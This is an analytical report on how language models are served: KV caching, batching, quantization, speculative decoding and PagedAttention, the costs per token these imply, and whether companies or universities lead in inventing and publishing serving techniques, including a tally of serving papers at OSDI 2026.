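# Academic and Industrial Research on Serving Language Models: Why Companies Lead, and Whether Compute or Incentives Explain It

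## How language models are served, and the claim that companies lead

Serving a language model means running a trained model for many users at once, at a speed they will accept and a cost the operator can afford. It includes scheduling requests, finding memory for them and routing them among machines. The computation that produces an answer, called inference, is only one part of serving. The hardware consists mostly of accelerators, which are chips that do the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs).

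Serving a model continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses it. *Building Open Source Inference Serving Systems* (Mo, 2026) cites an estimate that inference took about 60% of the energy Google spent on machine learning between 2019 and 2021. Mo, a leader of the open-source project vLLM who wrote this as a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that systems researchers long treated serving as an afterthought, and that new model designs appear monthly while the systems for running them efficiently lag by years.

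Universities and companies have both since worked on the problem. A common view is that companies now do the most important research, especially the few that train the leading models or run the largest data centres, because they pay for serving and can see how it works in practice. Judging that view requires some knowledge of how serving works, because hardware limits determine who saves money from a better method and what equipment an experiment needs.

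### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each run of the model over a sequence produces one new token, which the software appends to the sequence before running the model again. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) writes each run as xᵢ₊₁ = LLM(x₁ … xᵢ). An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 runs, and nobody knows beforehand whether an answer will have 5 tokens or 5,000.

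A serving engine is the software that runs the model for users, such as vLLM, SGLang or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. It avoids processing the whole text again in each run by storing results from attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. In every layer, attention computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, and compares the newest token with the keys and values of the tokens before it. Those vectors stay the same for the rest of the request, so the engine keeps them in accelerator memory as the KV cache and processes only the newest token at each step.

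A request has two phases. During prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache, while the user waits for the first token. During decode, it produces the rest of the answer one token at a time, and the cache grows with each token. Engineers measure time to first token and time between tokens separately.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) explains that prefill and decode strain different parts of the hardware. In prefill, the chip can fetch a weight (one of the model's learned numbers) from memory and use it for many tokens of the prompt, so arithmetic is often the bottleneck. In decode, the chip uses each fetched weight for only one token, so the arithmetic units finish almost at once and sit idle until more weights arrive. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory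 to the arithmetic units, therefore usually limits decode. Hardware trends have made this worse. By Ma and Patterson's figures, Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth grew only 17-fold.

Batching is the main way to avoid fetching the model's weights separately for each user. If 32 users are waiting for their next token, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it 32 times.

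Commercial services add more machinery around this core. In Latent Space's *The Inference Engineering Masterclass*, a podcast episode, Philip Kiely of the hosting company Baseten traces a 200,000-token request through the company's system. A router looks for a machine that already holds the KV cache for part of the prompt, so that prefill can skip that part. It is likely to find one if the request is the latest turn of a long coding session. One set of GPUs does the remaining prefill and passes the cache to another set for decode. During decode, a small draft model guesses a few tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in a single run, which is called speculative decoding. This works well only if the draft model suits the traffic, so one that Baseten has trained for code will do worse on a request to summarise the Harry Potter books.

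### What a token costs

The arithmetic for a single GPU is short enough to do in full. Take a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits, or one byte, each: 70 GB in all. Put it on a GPU with 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, which are the specifications of Nvidia's H100. Each decode step has to read all the weights:

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.021 s, or about 21 ms

One user gets about 48 tokens per second, or 172,000 per hour. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, a million tokens cost about $11.60. With 32 users in the batch, each step still takes about 21 ms but produces 32 tokens, so a million tokens cost about $0.36.

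That figure leaves out the KV cache. All users share the weights, but each has a separate cache, and the chip must read all the caches at every step. If the 32 caches total 10 GB, the step takes about 24 ms.

| Batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, weights only | 70 GB | 21 ms | 48 | $11.60 |
| 32 users, weights only | 70 GB | 21 ms | 1,530 | $0.36 |
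| 32 users, with 10 GB of KV cache | 80 GB | 24 ms | 1,340 | $0.41 |

In general, if the weights take up W, each request's cache takes up K, and the batch holds B requests, the chip reads W/B + K for every token it produces. A larger batch shrinks W/B but does not change K. Here K is about 0.31 GB, and reading the cache alone costs about five cents per million tokens, however many users share the weights.

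This GPU cannot get near those five cents because 70 GB of weights and 10 GB of cache fill its memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model of this size from Meta, needs about 0.33 MB of cache per token at 16-bit precision (80 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 vectors × 2 bytes). So 10 GB holds about 30,000 tokens, fewer than a thousand for each of the 32 users. A 200,000-token request like the one Kiely describes would need about 66 GB, close to the size of the model itself. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the cache can rival the weights in size. With requests that long, even an unlimited batch would only halve the memory read per token, from about 136 GB to 66 GB.

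Operators spread the model over several GPUs to support longer conversations or bigger batches. The GPUs must then exchange frequent small messages, and Ma and Patterson point out that network latency matters more than bandwidth for such messages.

Arithmetic also limits serving speed, but small batches are far from that limit. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total. At its peak of roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, an H100 does this in 0.07 ms, so a single user keeps the arithmetic units busy for about a third of one percent of each 21 ms step. At around 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Adding users beyond that point delays everyone's next token and barely lowers the cost per token.

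A bigger batch slows the stream of text each user receives, and users often lose patience. Operators have begun to charge more for faster output. *The Economics of LLM Inference*, a blog post by mlechner, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic's faster tier for its Claude model delivered roughly 2.5 times the speed at three times the price. The post attributes such differences to batch size and scheduling priority.

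An engine also doesn't know in advance how long an answer will be. If it reserves memory for the longest possible answer, most of that memory goes unused. PagedAttention, the technique at the core of vLLM, allocates cache memory in small blocks as the answer grows. Mo puts the waste at 60 to 80% of the memory in earlier systems and under 4% with PagedAttention.

All these costs are optimistic, because they ignore prefill and assume that the GPU reads at full bandwidth around the clock and always has enough users. The $2 hourly price is also a round number. mlechner found an H100 at $6.88 per hour on demand from Amazon's cloud and estimated a little over $1 per hour for a three-year reservation elsewhere. The last row of the table becomes $1.43 per million tokens at $6.88 per hour and $0.21 at $1. An operator can therefore cut its costs more than sixfold, without doing any research, by switching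 from on-demand rental to the cheaper reservation.

### Who serves models and who studies serving

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the most capable models and sell access to them. Hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba) run data centres at the largest scale; Google belongs in both groups. Independent hosting companies such as Baseten, Together AI and Fireworks serve many models, mostly ones whose weights anyone can download. Among the chip makers, Nvidia writes serving software for its own GPUs, while Groq and Cerebras design chips specifically for fast inference.

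These companies face different costs even on identical hardware. An operator has to own or reserve enough GPUs for the busiest hour, and still pays for them when demand is low. According to a post by mlechner, frontier labs can fill the quiet hours with training runs and experiments, and hosting platforms can balance demand for one model against demand for another. A business that serves one model to its own staff can do neither. mlechner attributes the labs' cost advantage to this flexibility and expressly denies that better software or smarter engineers explain it. If this is right, low prices are weak evidence of a research lead.

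The best-known university example is Berkeley, where vLLM began. Much other work comes from teams that include both university and company staff. The programme for OSDI, a leading conference on operating systems, opens with Strata, a system for storing and reusing KV caches (USENIX, 2026). Its authors come from Stanford, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Colorado Boulder, Carnegie Mellon, Michigan and Nvidia, and three of them list both Nvidia and a university. A tally that counted Strata as either a company paper or a university paper would therefore be misleading.

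Software moves between academia and industry as easily as people do. Kiely says every hosting company runs its own proprietary mix of open-source components and in-house work, and that the open-source engines can usually get a newly released model to produce tokens without much trouble. The companies put their own effort into making the model run fast and reliably.

### The argument for a company lead

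The argument below is a reconstruction from a common view. Several people have stated parts of it.

1. Companies lead on serving: the most consequential research on it now happens inside frontier labs and hyperscalers.
2. These companies gain the most from cheaper serving, because they pay the largest bills.
3. They have access that outsiders lack: to production traces (records of real requests, with their arrival times, lengths and reuse of earlier text), to unreleased models and hardware, and to the people who operate large services.
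4. The gain and the access together cause the lead.

The complaint behind this claim is older than language models. Matuschak, in *Academic HCI seems irrelevant to contemporary invention in computing*, quotes the programmer Rob Pike, who argued in 2000 that a realistic modern system takes more person-years than most university departments have, and more calendar years than a graduate student can give. Welsh (2010), in *will darpa save computer science*, reported that his colleague Steve Gribble had returned from a sabbatical at Google convinced that no university group could compete with it. Welsh thought that too many academics were doing "industry research in the small", on horizons of two or three years, and should look much further ahead. He named David Patterson's laboratory at Berkeley as an exception, though one that took a lot of industry money.

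Neither man was writing about serving. Pike's reason, a shortage of labour and time, is not among the four premises, though it may belong there.

Premise 1 depends heavily on what "lead" means. A company could lead by inventing techniques, by publishing them, or by running the best system in private, and it could do one of these without the others. Patterson, who now works at Google, and Ma report that companies wrote about 40% of the papers at computer architecture conferences in 1976 and under 4% at the field's main symposium in 2025. They interpret the decline as a near disconnect between research and practice. These conferences cover hardware design, so the numbers apply only loosely to serving, but they do show that companies can dominate what gets built while publishing very few of the papers.

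The word "consequential" is also unclear. The position paper *Democratizing LLM Efficiency* (2025) accepts something close to premise 2 but presents it as a problem. It argues that today's efficiency research benefits a few large technology companies, while thousands of hospitals, schools and smaller organisations get nothing they can use. Those organisations need methods that work on modest hardware and require little expertise. Someone who judges how consequential research is by those needs could accept that hyperscalers gain the most from cheaper tokens and still deny that they do the most important research.

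Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, comes closest to being a named advocate of premise 3. *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?* (Brooker, 2025) argues that academic systems research suffers most from its choice of problems, partly because it is disconnected from the problems that users of systems face. This only partly supports the premise, because Brooker calls disconnection the short-term reason and gives more weight to the fact that forming a vision of the future is harder than improving a number, a difficulty that access to a company's logs would not remove.

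Access to usage data does not divide neatly between companies and everyone else. In *TraceLab*, a University of Washington project, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded their own group's everyday use of coding agents and released the trace so that others could use it to design systems. Baseten promises customers of its shared service that it will not retain their data. Kiely says the company therefore does not know exactly what traffic it carries, and trains its general draft models on public datasets instead.

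Premise 4 is the causal claim, and it does not follow from the other three. Companies could lead, gain the most and see the most, and the reason they lead could still be something else they have.

### The rival explanation

Universities may trail mainly because they lack accelerators, which this report calls the compute explanation. The incentive explanation is that they trail mainly because companies keep the money they save by serving models more cheaply, while academics are rewarded for novel papers, citations, grants and graduating students. Premise 4 combines the incentive explanation with a separate claim about access, since a university group could have both the motive and the hardware and still lack access to production traces.

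"Compute" here means the number of accelerators a group can use, along with their memory and networking. In hardware papers the word often means only arithmetic speed, which rarely limits decoding. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* uses this narrower sense when it concludes that the binding constraints are memory and software, "not a shortage of compute". That conclusion is about chip design and has no bearing on whether a university can afford enough chips.

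Raffel (2026), in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, states the compute view for machine learning in general. Raffel writes that academics work at small scale because they cannot make the investment that frontier work demands, not because they prefer to. yakinrubaiat, in *The Quiet Crisis in Computer Science Academia*, likewise describes a cost of entry that most academic groups can no longer afford. Raffel also objects to the premise of comparing academia with industry. Some research in Raffel's lab has deliberately aimed to be useless to industry, and a group with that aim would not see itself as trailing companies.

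Much of the evidence fits both the compute and the incentive explanations, because the companies with the largest serving bills also own the most accelerators. According to the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), most of the papers it covers test their designs on academic clusters of 4 to 64 accelerators or on synthetic requests. The small clusters suggest that researchers lack hardware, while the synthetic requests suggest that they lack real traffic, which a hardware grant would not supply. Gribble's verdict on Google doesn't settle the question either. It predates the scramble for AI chips, but in 2010 Google already had far more machines than any university.

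The compute explanation should be weaker for some parts of serving than for others. *Beyond GPUs*, a session at the networking conference SIGCOMM, lists request routing, scheduling, cache management and network transport among the components of a large serving system, and says that many such topics can be studied without GPUs. The session also promoted an open-source serving framework, so its organisers had reason to make the field sound welcoming. But if the claim is right, a university group with few accelerators could do leading work on routing or cache management, and a wide company lead in those areas would need another explanation.

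## Who invented, published and deployed the main serving techniques

Premise 1 is that companies lead on serving. A company could lead in four ways: by inventing the important techniques first, by publishing them first, by supplying the methods that most operators use, or by serving tokens at the lowest cost at the largest scale, whoever invented its methods. Papers show who published first, and open-source code is good evidence of what operators outside the largest companies use. Invention is harder to date because a company can use a method for years before outsiders hear of it. Cost is the hardest to judge because the largest operators rarely reveal what a token costs them, and their prices also depend on how well they keep their hardware busy when demand is low.

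The people who invent a technique and the people who publish it can differ, even inside one company. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues published a way of shrinking the KV cache in *GQA* (2023) and noted that Markus Rabe had developed it independently. For Rabe's version, they cite code in a public Google repository.

Current serving engines rely heavily on eight techniques. Multi-query attention, weight quantization, speculative decoding and FlashAttention reduce memory traffic per token. Continuous batching, PagedAttention, prefix reuse and the separation of prefill from decode let more users share the same hardware.

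### Reading less memory for each token

The attention part of a model has several heads, which compute different relations between tokens in parallel. In the original design, each head has its own keys and values, so the KV cache grows with the number of heads. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, proposed multi-query attention, in which all heads share a single set of keys and values and only the queries, the vectors each head compares with the keys, remain separate. Shazeer, the paper's sole author, worked at Google.

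The paper explains the benefit by counting memory accesses per arithmetic operation. During decode, this ratio grows as n/d + 1/b, where n is the length of the text, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token) and b is the batch size. A bigger batch shrinks only the second term. Sharing keys and values among h heads divides the first term by h and adds a negligible 1/d. In the formula W/B + K, batching shrinks W/B and multi-query attention shrinks K.

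Shazeer tested multi-query attention on a small translation model with eight heads. With 1,024 sentences in the batch, one decode step took 3.9 ms instead of 47 ms. BLEU, a standard score for translations, fell from 26.7 to 26.5. Google later used multi-query attention in PaLM, its 2022 large language model.

Larger models did not always take to it so well. Ainslie and colleagues, also at Google, reported that multi-query attention could lower quality and make training unstable. Their compromise, grouped-query attention, divides the heads into groups and gives each group one set of keys and values. They converted an existing model by averaging the heads within each group and then training it further, with 5% of the original training compute. On T5-XXL, an older Google model, the three designs compared as follows:

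| Design | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| Multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |

Meta adopted the grouped design for Llama 3 70B, where 64 heads share eight sets of keys and values. If each head had its own set, each token would take up 2.6 MB of cache instead of 0.33 MB, and a 200,000-token request would need about 520 GB. Whoever trains the model makes this choice, and *Democratizing LLM Efficiency* points out that organisations that cannot afford to train large models have to accept the architecture they are given.

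Weight quantization, by contrast, works on a finished model. It stores each weight in fewer bits, so the chip has less to read. Going from 8 bits to 4 would cut the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example from 70 GB to 35 GB. A decode step for a single user would take half as long, and the 80 GB GPU would have room to cache about 137,000 tokens instead of about 30,000.

Crudely rounding a model's weights to 4 bits damages the model, but two methods from 2022 and 2023 made 4-bit weights practical. GPTQ, by Elias Frantar and colleagues at IST Austria, ETH Zurich and the company Neural Magic, rounds the weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel the error. It compressed a 175-billion-weight model to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four GPU-hours. Ji Lin and colleagues at MIT, Nvidia and other institutions found that about 1% of the weights matter far more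 than the rest because they multiply large inputs. Their method, AWQ, scales those weights up before rounding so that they lose less precision.

Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of each reading of the weights because the large model checks all the draft model's guesses in one run. Suppose the draft model gave a guessed token probability q and the large model gives it p. The engine accepts the guess if p is at least q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose p exceeds q, in proportion to p − q. The output then follows the large model's probabilities exactly, so quality does not suffer.

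If the engine accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft model makes g guesses, a run yields (1 − aᵍ⁺¹)/(1 − a) tokens on average. For a = 0.8 and g = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens. With a single user, checking the guesses adds almost no time, because the arithmetic for five positions takes an H100 about 0.35 ms of a 21 ms step. With 300 users in the batch, the GPU has no idle arithmetic capacity left for checking guesses.

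Speculative decoding also comes mainly from Google. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google Research published it in November 2022 and reported that it made T5-XXL two to three times faster. Within three months, Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind, also owned by Google's parent company, reported a similar speedup on a 70-billion-parameter model. Mitchell Stern and colleagues at Berkeley and Google had published a forerunner in 2018.

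*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reduces memory traffic within attention. During prefill, attention scores every token of the prompt against the others, which produces an N × N table for N tokens. Standard software writes this table to the accelerator's main memory, then reads it back to turn the scores into proportions (the softmax). FlashAttention avoids storing the table by computing it in tiles small enough to fit in on-chip memory. On Nvidia's A100, this memory is roughly ten times faster than main memory but holds only 192 KB per processor.

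The softmax makes this difficult, because it divides each entry by a sum over the whole row, and the chip has seen only part of the row. The method therefore keeps two running numbers for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum so far, ℓ. When it combines two tiles, it computes

m = max(m₁, m₂) and ℓ = e^(m₁−m) ℓ₁ + e^(m₂−m) ℓ₂

and rescales the partial output to match. The result is the same as that of ordinary attention. In one training benchmark the arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the running time from 41.7 ms to 7.3 ms.

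The FlashAttention team came from Stanford and the University at Buffalo and was mostly interested in training. In serving, the method helps most during prefill, because a decode step has only one row of scores. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports a usual speedup of two to three times over the standard implementation in PyTorch, the most common software for neural networks. It also reports that grouped-query attention increases the saving, since there are fewer keys and values to move. FlashAttention drew on earlier work, some of it from industry. Dao and colleagues describe tiling as an established technique, and two Nvidia engineers, Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein, had published the running softmax in 2018.

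### Keeping more users on the same hardware

Batching requests saves money only while the batch is full, but a simple engine keeps a batch together until its longest answer ends. If one request finishes after 5 tokens and another produces 500, the first one's place stays empty until the second is done, and new arrivals have to wait. Orca, a system that Gyeong-In Yu and colleagues presented at OSDI in 2022, re-forms the batch after every step, so finished requests leave at once and waiting ones take their places. Engineers now call this continuous batching.

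Yu's team came from Seoul National University and FriendliAI, a company that one of its members founded. The team reported that, on a model the size of GPT-3, Orca achieved up to 36.9 times the throughput of Nvidia's FasterTransformer at the same latency. Researchers at Tsinghua and New York University had already described a scheme similar to Orca's, called cellular batching, in 2018, for an older kind of neural network.

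Once the batch is flexible, KV cache memory limits its size. Kwon, Li and colleagues introduced PagedAttention in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023). The technique recovers the space that earlier engines reserved for long answers but never used.

PagedAttention's solution comes from operating systems, which divide a program's memory into pages and place them wherever there is room. With blocks of four tokens, a seven-token prompt takes two blocks, and the engine adds a third, from anywhere in memory, only at the ninth token. A request can therefore waste at most part of one block. A table records where each request's blocks are. Two requests can also share a block, which the engine copies only when one of them needs to write to it.

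Kwon and colleagues reported that vLLM achieved two to four times the throughput of FasterTransformer and Orca at the same latency. All of them were at Berkeley, Stanford or UC San Diego except one independent researcher. Orca's code was not public, so they had to write their own version for the comparison. They released vLLM as open source, which helps explain why many engineers first used continuous batching through vLLM.

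The same paper describes a simple form of prefix reuse, in which an operator could reserve blocks for a prompt opening that it knew many users would share, such as a long set of instructions. SGLang, which Lianmin Zheng and colleagues released at the end of 2023, made this automatic. It keeps the cache of finished requests in a tree that branches wherever two texts diverge. The engine matches each new request against the tree, skips prefill for the part that matches and computes the rest. When memory runs out, it discards the least recently used entries. The team, mostly from Stanford and Berkeley, reported up to 6.4 times the throughput of other systems on tasks with much shared text.

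Prefill also slows decode when the two share a GPU. By the earlier figures, a 10,000-token prompt needs at least 0.7 seconds of arithmetic on an H100, in which time every other user in the batch could have received about 30 tokens. Two papers proposed running the phases on separate machines. Splitwise came from the University of Washington and Microsoft in November 2023, and DistServe came from Peking University, UC San Diego and the Chinese model developer StepFun two months later. Splitwise reported 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost. DistServe reported serving up to 7.4 times as many requests within its latency targets. The two results are hard to compare because they use different measures.

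The drawback of separation is that the cache has to be sent from one machine to the other. For the 10,000-token prompt, the cache is about 3.3 GB on Llama 3 70B, which takes 0.07 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit link and 2.6 seconds over 10-gigabit Ethernet. Large data centres have the faster network, which many smaller operators lack.

### Where the techniques came from and who uses them

The table treats a team as mixed if its authors include both university and company staff.

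| Technique | First full paper | Team | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Shazeer, 2019 | Company: Google | PaLM; grouped form in Llama 3 70B |
| FlashAttention | Dao and colleagues, 2022 | University: Stanford, Buffalo | Standard in training and serving software |
| Continuous batching | Orca, 2022 | Mixed: Seoul National, FriendliAI | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM |
| Weight quantization to 4 bits | GPTQ, 2022; AWQ, 2023 | Mixed: IST Austria, ETH Zurich, Neural Magic; MIT, Nvidia and others | Compressed versions of open models |
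| Speculative decoding | Leviathan and colleagues, 2022 | Company: Google | vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, Baseten |
| PagedAttention | Kwon and colleagues, 2023 | University: Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego | vLLM, TensorRT-LLM |
| Automatic prefix reuse | SGLang, 2023 | University: Stanford, Berkeley and others | SGLang, vLLM, Baseten |
| Separate prefill and decode | Splitwise, 2023; DistServe, 2024 | Mixed: Washington, Microsoft; Peking, UC San Diego, StepFun | Baseten, SGLang |

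Companies published two of the eight techniques on their own, universities published three, and mixed teams published three. Premise 1 covers only frontier labs and hyperscalers. Google or Microsoft staff were authors in three of the eight rows, and the companies in most of the other rows were start-ups or chip makers. Premise 1 does not fit this history as a claim about who published first.

Much of the academic research on serving comes from one network of researchers around Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego, rather than from computer science departments in general. Five of the nine people who wrote the vLLM paper also co-wrote the SGLang paper, and a sixth, Hao Zhang, co-wrote DistServe.

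Deployment is harder to credit to either academia or industry, because serving engines combine techniques from both. A vLLM server running Llama 3 70B uses Google's method for shrinking the cache, Stanford's for computing attention, Seoul's for batching and Berkeley's for managing memory. Less is known publicly about what the frontier labs use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge less for prompt text that is already in their caches, so they evidently reuse prefixes, but outsiders cannot tell whether they took the method from SGLang or already had their own.

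The dates are also a problem, because premise 1 is that the most consequential work happens inside companies *now*, and the newest paper in the table is from January 2024. Universities could have led in 2023 and lost the lead since.

### What researchers published at OSDI in 2026

USENIX's *OSDI '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) lists the authors, affiliations and abstract of every paper at the July meeting. Fifteen papers are mainly about serving language models, counting any whose abstract presents a way to run, schedule, cache, route or monitor the inference of a trained language model. The count excludes work on training, including reinforcement learning, and general work on compilers and GPU networks. A team is mixed if at least one author lists a company and at least one lists a university or public laboratory. An author who lists both counts for both.

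| Team | Papers | Number | Report use in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Strata, ECHO, LMetric, Prism, SPEX, Murakkab, StriaTrace, BatchGen, and a Tsinghua–Xingyun system for local use | 9 | 4 |
| University or public laboratory only | DirectKV, EcoServe, OpenTela, Kairox, ADAngel, and a Korea University paper on splitting models across GPUs | 6 | 1 |
| Company only | None | 0 | 0 |

Three more papers are borderline: UEP, on communication between GPUs; MPK, a compiler for inference; and Sereno, which runs models on phones. Including them changes the split to eleven mixed, seven university and no company papers.

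The share of papers with company co-authors varied so much between sessions that looking at one session alone would give the wrong idea of the conference. In the first session on KV caches, four of the five papers had co-authors from companies, including Nvidia, Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. The fifth, DirectKV, came from the University of Virginia. Two days later, none of the five papers in a session on resource-efficient serving had a company co-author.

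None of the fifteen serving papers has only company authors, although OSDI accepted at least five such papers on other subjects, including one from Google on automatic code optimisation and one from Amazon on testing its storage service. No author of the fifteen lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an affiliation. Alibaba appears on three of the papers and Microsoft on one. The first author of each of the fifteen lists a university, and in systems research the first author is usually the student who did most of the work.

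Company co-authors do seem to help systems get deployed. Strata, LMetric, Prism and StriaTrace all report production use, and Prism's memory manager runs on more than 10,000 GPUs. Among university-only systems, only OpenTela, from ETH Zurich and others, reports production use. It joins the computing clusters of several research institutions into a single service, which handled 15 billion tokens for over a thousand researchers in 22 months. That averages roughly 260 tokens per second, about a sixth of the 1,530 that the single H100 in the earlier example produces with 32 users, ignoring the cache.

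A count like this cannot show who has the best methods. Companies, unlike academics, do not have to publish, so a frontier lab that halved its serving costs last year may appear nowhere in the programme. The count also covers only one conference in one year and gives every paper the same weight, although PagedAttention alone has probably mattered more than most whole sessions.

The abstracts are also limited because they mostly compare new systems with public software. Six of the fifteen describe a system that is compared with, or built on, vLLM or SGLang. This confirms that researchers use these engines widely, but a system that beats vLLM may still be worse than what a large company runs privately.

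LMetric, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, is a rare case of a technique compared with both vLLM and a scheduler already in production. For each request, it multiplies two numbers for every machine, the prompt tokens the machine would still have to process and the size of its current batch, and picks the machine with the lowest product. According to the abstract in USENIX's programme, this cut the time to first token by 92% compared with vLLM and by 39% compared with the production scheduler. It cut the time for each later token by 24% and 51%, respectively.

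The abstract does not give the workload behind each of those figures, but if they come from the same one, the production scheduler delivered first tokens nearly eight times as fast as vLLM and took about one and a half times as long over each later token. An easy-to-implement formula improved on both systems. This is a single case, but it hardly suggests that private systems are better on every measure.

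### Consequential for whom?

So far "consequential" has meant roughly "useful to whoever serves a lot of tokens". Raffel objects to judging academic work in general by that kind of standard, and argues in the August 2026 essay that people in industry who call academic research useless are assuming that research is useful only if it improves a product or makes a company money. Raffel's group has worked on ways for decentralised communities to build powerful models together. A former colleague at Google called this a fitting academic project because it lay outside what large companies do. Raffel is also drawn to research on the risks of AI, which may conflict with what industry wants.

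The essay also defends small-scale work because most researchers and practitioners work at fairly small scale, so a method that reliably helps them is worth having even if it doesn't help at the frontier. Raffel concedes that methods often fail when someone reimplements them elsewhere, and cites a paper from the group in which most proposed improvements to the Transformer, the standard design for language models, did not carry over to new code.

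Serving research may suffer less from this. PagedAttention, FlashAttention and speculative decoding leave the model's answers essentially unchanged, so an engineer only has to check that the software runs correctly and faster. That could be one reason companies adopted university work on serving so readily.

*Democratizing LLM Efficiency*, by Hen-Hsen Huang of Academia Sinica in Taipei, argues that efficiency research tends to assume unlimited demand, in which case fixed costs hardly matter. But a hospital's demand is limited by its number of patients, and it may have a single GPU, a few requests at a time and a small IT staff with many other duties. The fixed cost of setting up and maintaining an efficiency method can then exceed everything it saves. Huang wants benchmarks to count that overhead, including the cost of expertise, and names speculative decoding and mixture-of-experts models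 among the methods that lose their advantage at small scale. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its parts for each token but has to keep all of them in memory.

In the earlier example, serving one user at a time on the GPU costs $11.60 per million tokens, and serving 32 together costs $0.36. Continuous batching and PagedAttention help operators move towards the lower figure, but they do almost nothing for a clinic whose doctors rarely send two requests at once. Halving the size of the weights would cut that clinic's cost to about $5.80. GPTQ, which shrinks the weights, may therefore be the most valuable technique in the table for the clinic, though it is only one saving among many for a large service.

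The case against speculative decoding is weaker. The technique uses computing capacity that would otherwise be idle, and a single user leaves far more of it idle than a full batch does, so the speedup should be greatest at small scale. Huang's objection is stronger when applied to the extra memory and the work of keeping a draft model matched to the main one. Recent systems are also evidence against the broader claim. Sereno, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses speculative decoding on commercial smartphones. It made the language model 26% faster on average and reduced interference with other apps. The Tsinghua–Xingyun system runs the full version of DeepSeek-V3, a very large mixture-of-experts model, at 21.5 tokens per second on ordinary processors and consumer GPUs. Both systems took specialists to build, which is partly Huang's point, but a hospital would not have to repeat their work.

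Universities have a stronger position among these operators. EcoServe, from Sun Yat-sen University, targets clusters that lack the fast networks needed to separate prefill from decode. It reported about twice the throughput of four well-known systems, including DistServe, on 32 modest GPUs connected by Ethernet. Kairox speeds up models on home computers, and OpenTela serves institutions whose machines were built for scheduled batch jobs. None of the three has company authors. Hyperscalers have little use for any of these systems, but OpenTela may matter more to a public university than the next improvement in Google's data centres.

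None of this refutes a claim about serving costs, because whether a method makes tokens cheaper at a given scale doesn't depend on whether universities should be looking for such methods. Raffel's argument rules out inferring that academics are failing from the fact that companies lead on serving, but premise 1 doesn't include that inference. Huang's argument is stronger against the premise, because the ranking of techniques does change with the size of the operator. A defender of premise 1 could respond by limiting it to the largest services. The claim is most plausible there, but also hardest to check, because it rests on methods that companies may never have published.

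## How much companies know that they have not published

A defender of premise 1 can still argue that the largest services run on methods no outsider has seen. Woosuk Kwon, who started vLLM, allows for this possibility. In The a16z Show's *Inferact* (2026), a podcast interview, Kwon recalled that the work began in 2022, when a Berkeley lab put Meta's open model OPT online as a demonstration and it ran very slowly. Kwon expected to spend a couple of weeks speeding it up, but found many open problems that were, in Kwon's description, brand new, at least outside the frontier labs.

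OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, so its engineers must have encountered the problem of unpredictable answer lengths about two years before Kwon did. Kwon did not claim to know whether they had solved it.

Simon Mo, who founded Inferact with Kwon to build on vLLM, said companies repeatedly told the team that they had adopted vLLM because they could not keep up with it. On The a16z Show, Mo estimated that 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs run vLLM around the clock. But Mo has a company to promote, and firms that are happy with a private engine have no reason to contact the team.

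Outsiders who want better evidence have to work backwards from prices, financial accounts, leaks and response times.

### Prices and profit margins

Suppose an operator pays H dollars per hour for a GPU that produces T tokens per second when busy, and keeps it busy for a fraction u of the time. If a fraction m of the price is profit, the price per token is

p = H / (3,600 × T × u × (1 − m))

Better serving methods mainly raise T, but an outsider sees only the price, p. The H100 rents quoted earlier ranged from about $1 to $6.88 per hour. If u could be anywhere from 40% to 80% and m anywhere from zero to 60%, the same price could reflect values of T that differ by as much as a factor of about 34 (6.88 × 2 × 2.5). Even an exact figure for T would not show whether a company had better serving methods, because a smaller model on the same software also produces more tokens.

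List prices can depart from costs. Epoch AI, a research institute, notes that OpenAI doubles the price of all input tokens once a request to its GPT-5.6 models exceeds 272,000 of them, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. The institute measured that 1,000 extra tokens around that point add less than 0.02 seconds to a wait of about 4.5 seconds for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the sudden doubling is unlikely to track cost closely. OpenAI may use it mainly to discourage long prompts.

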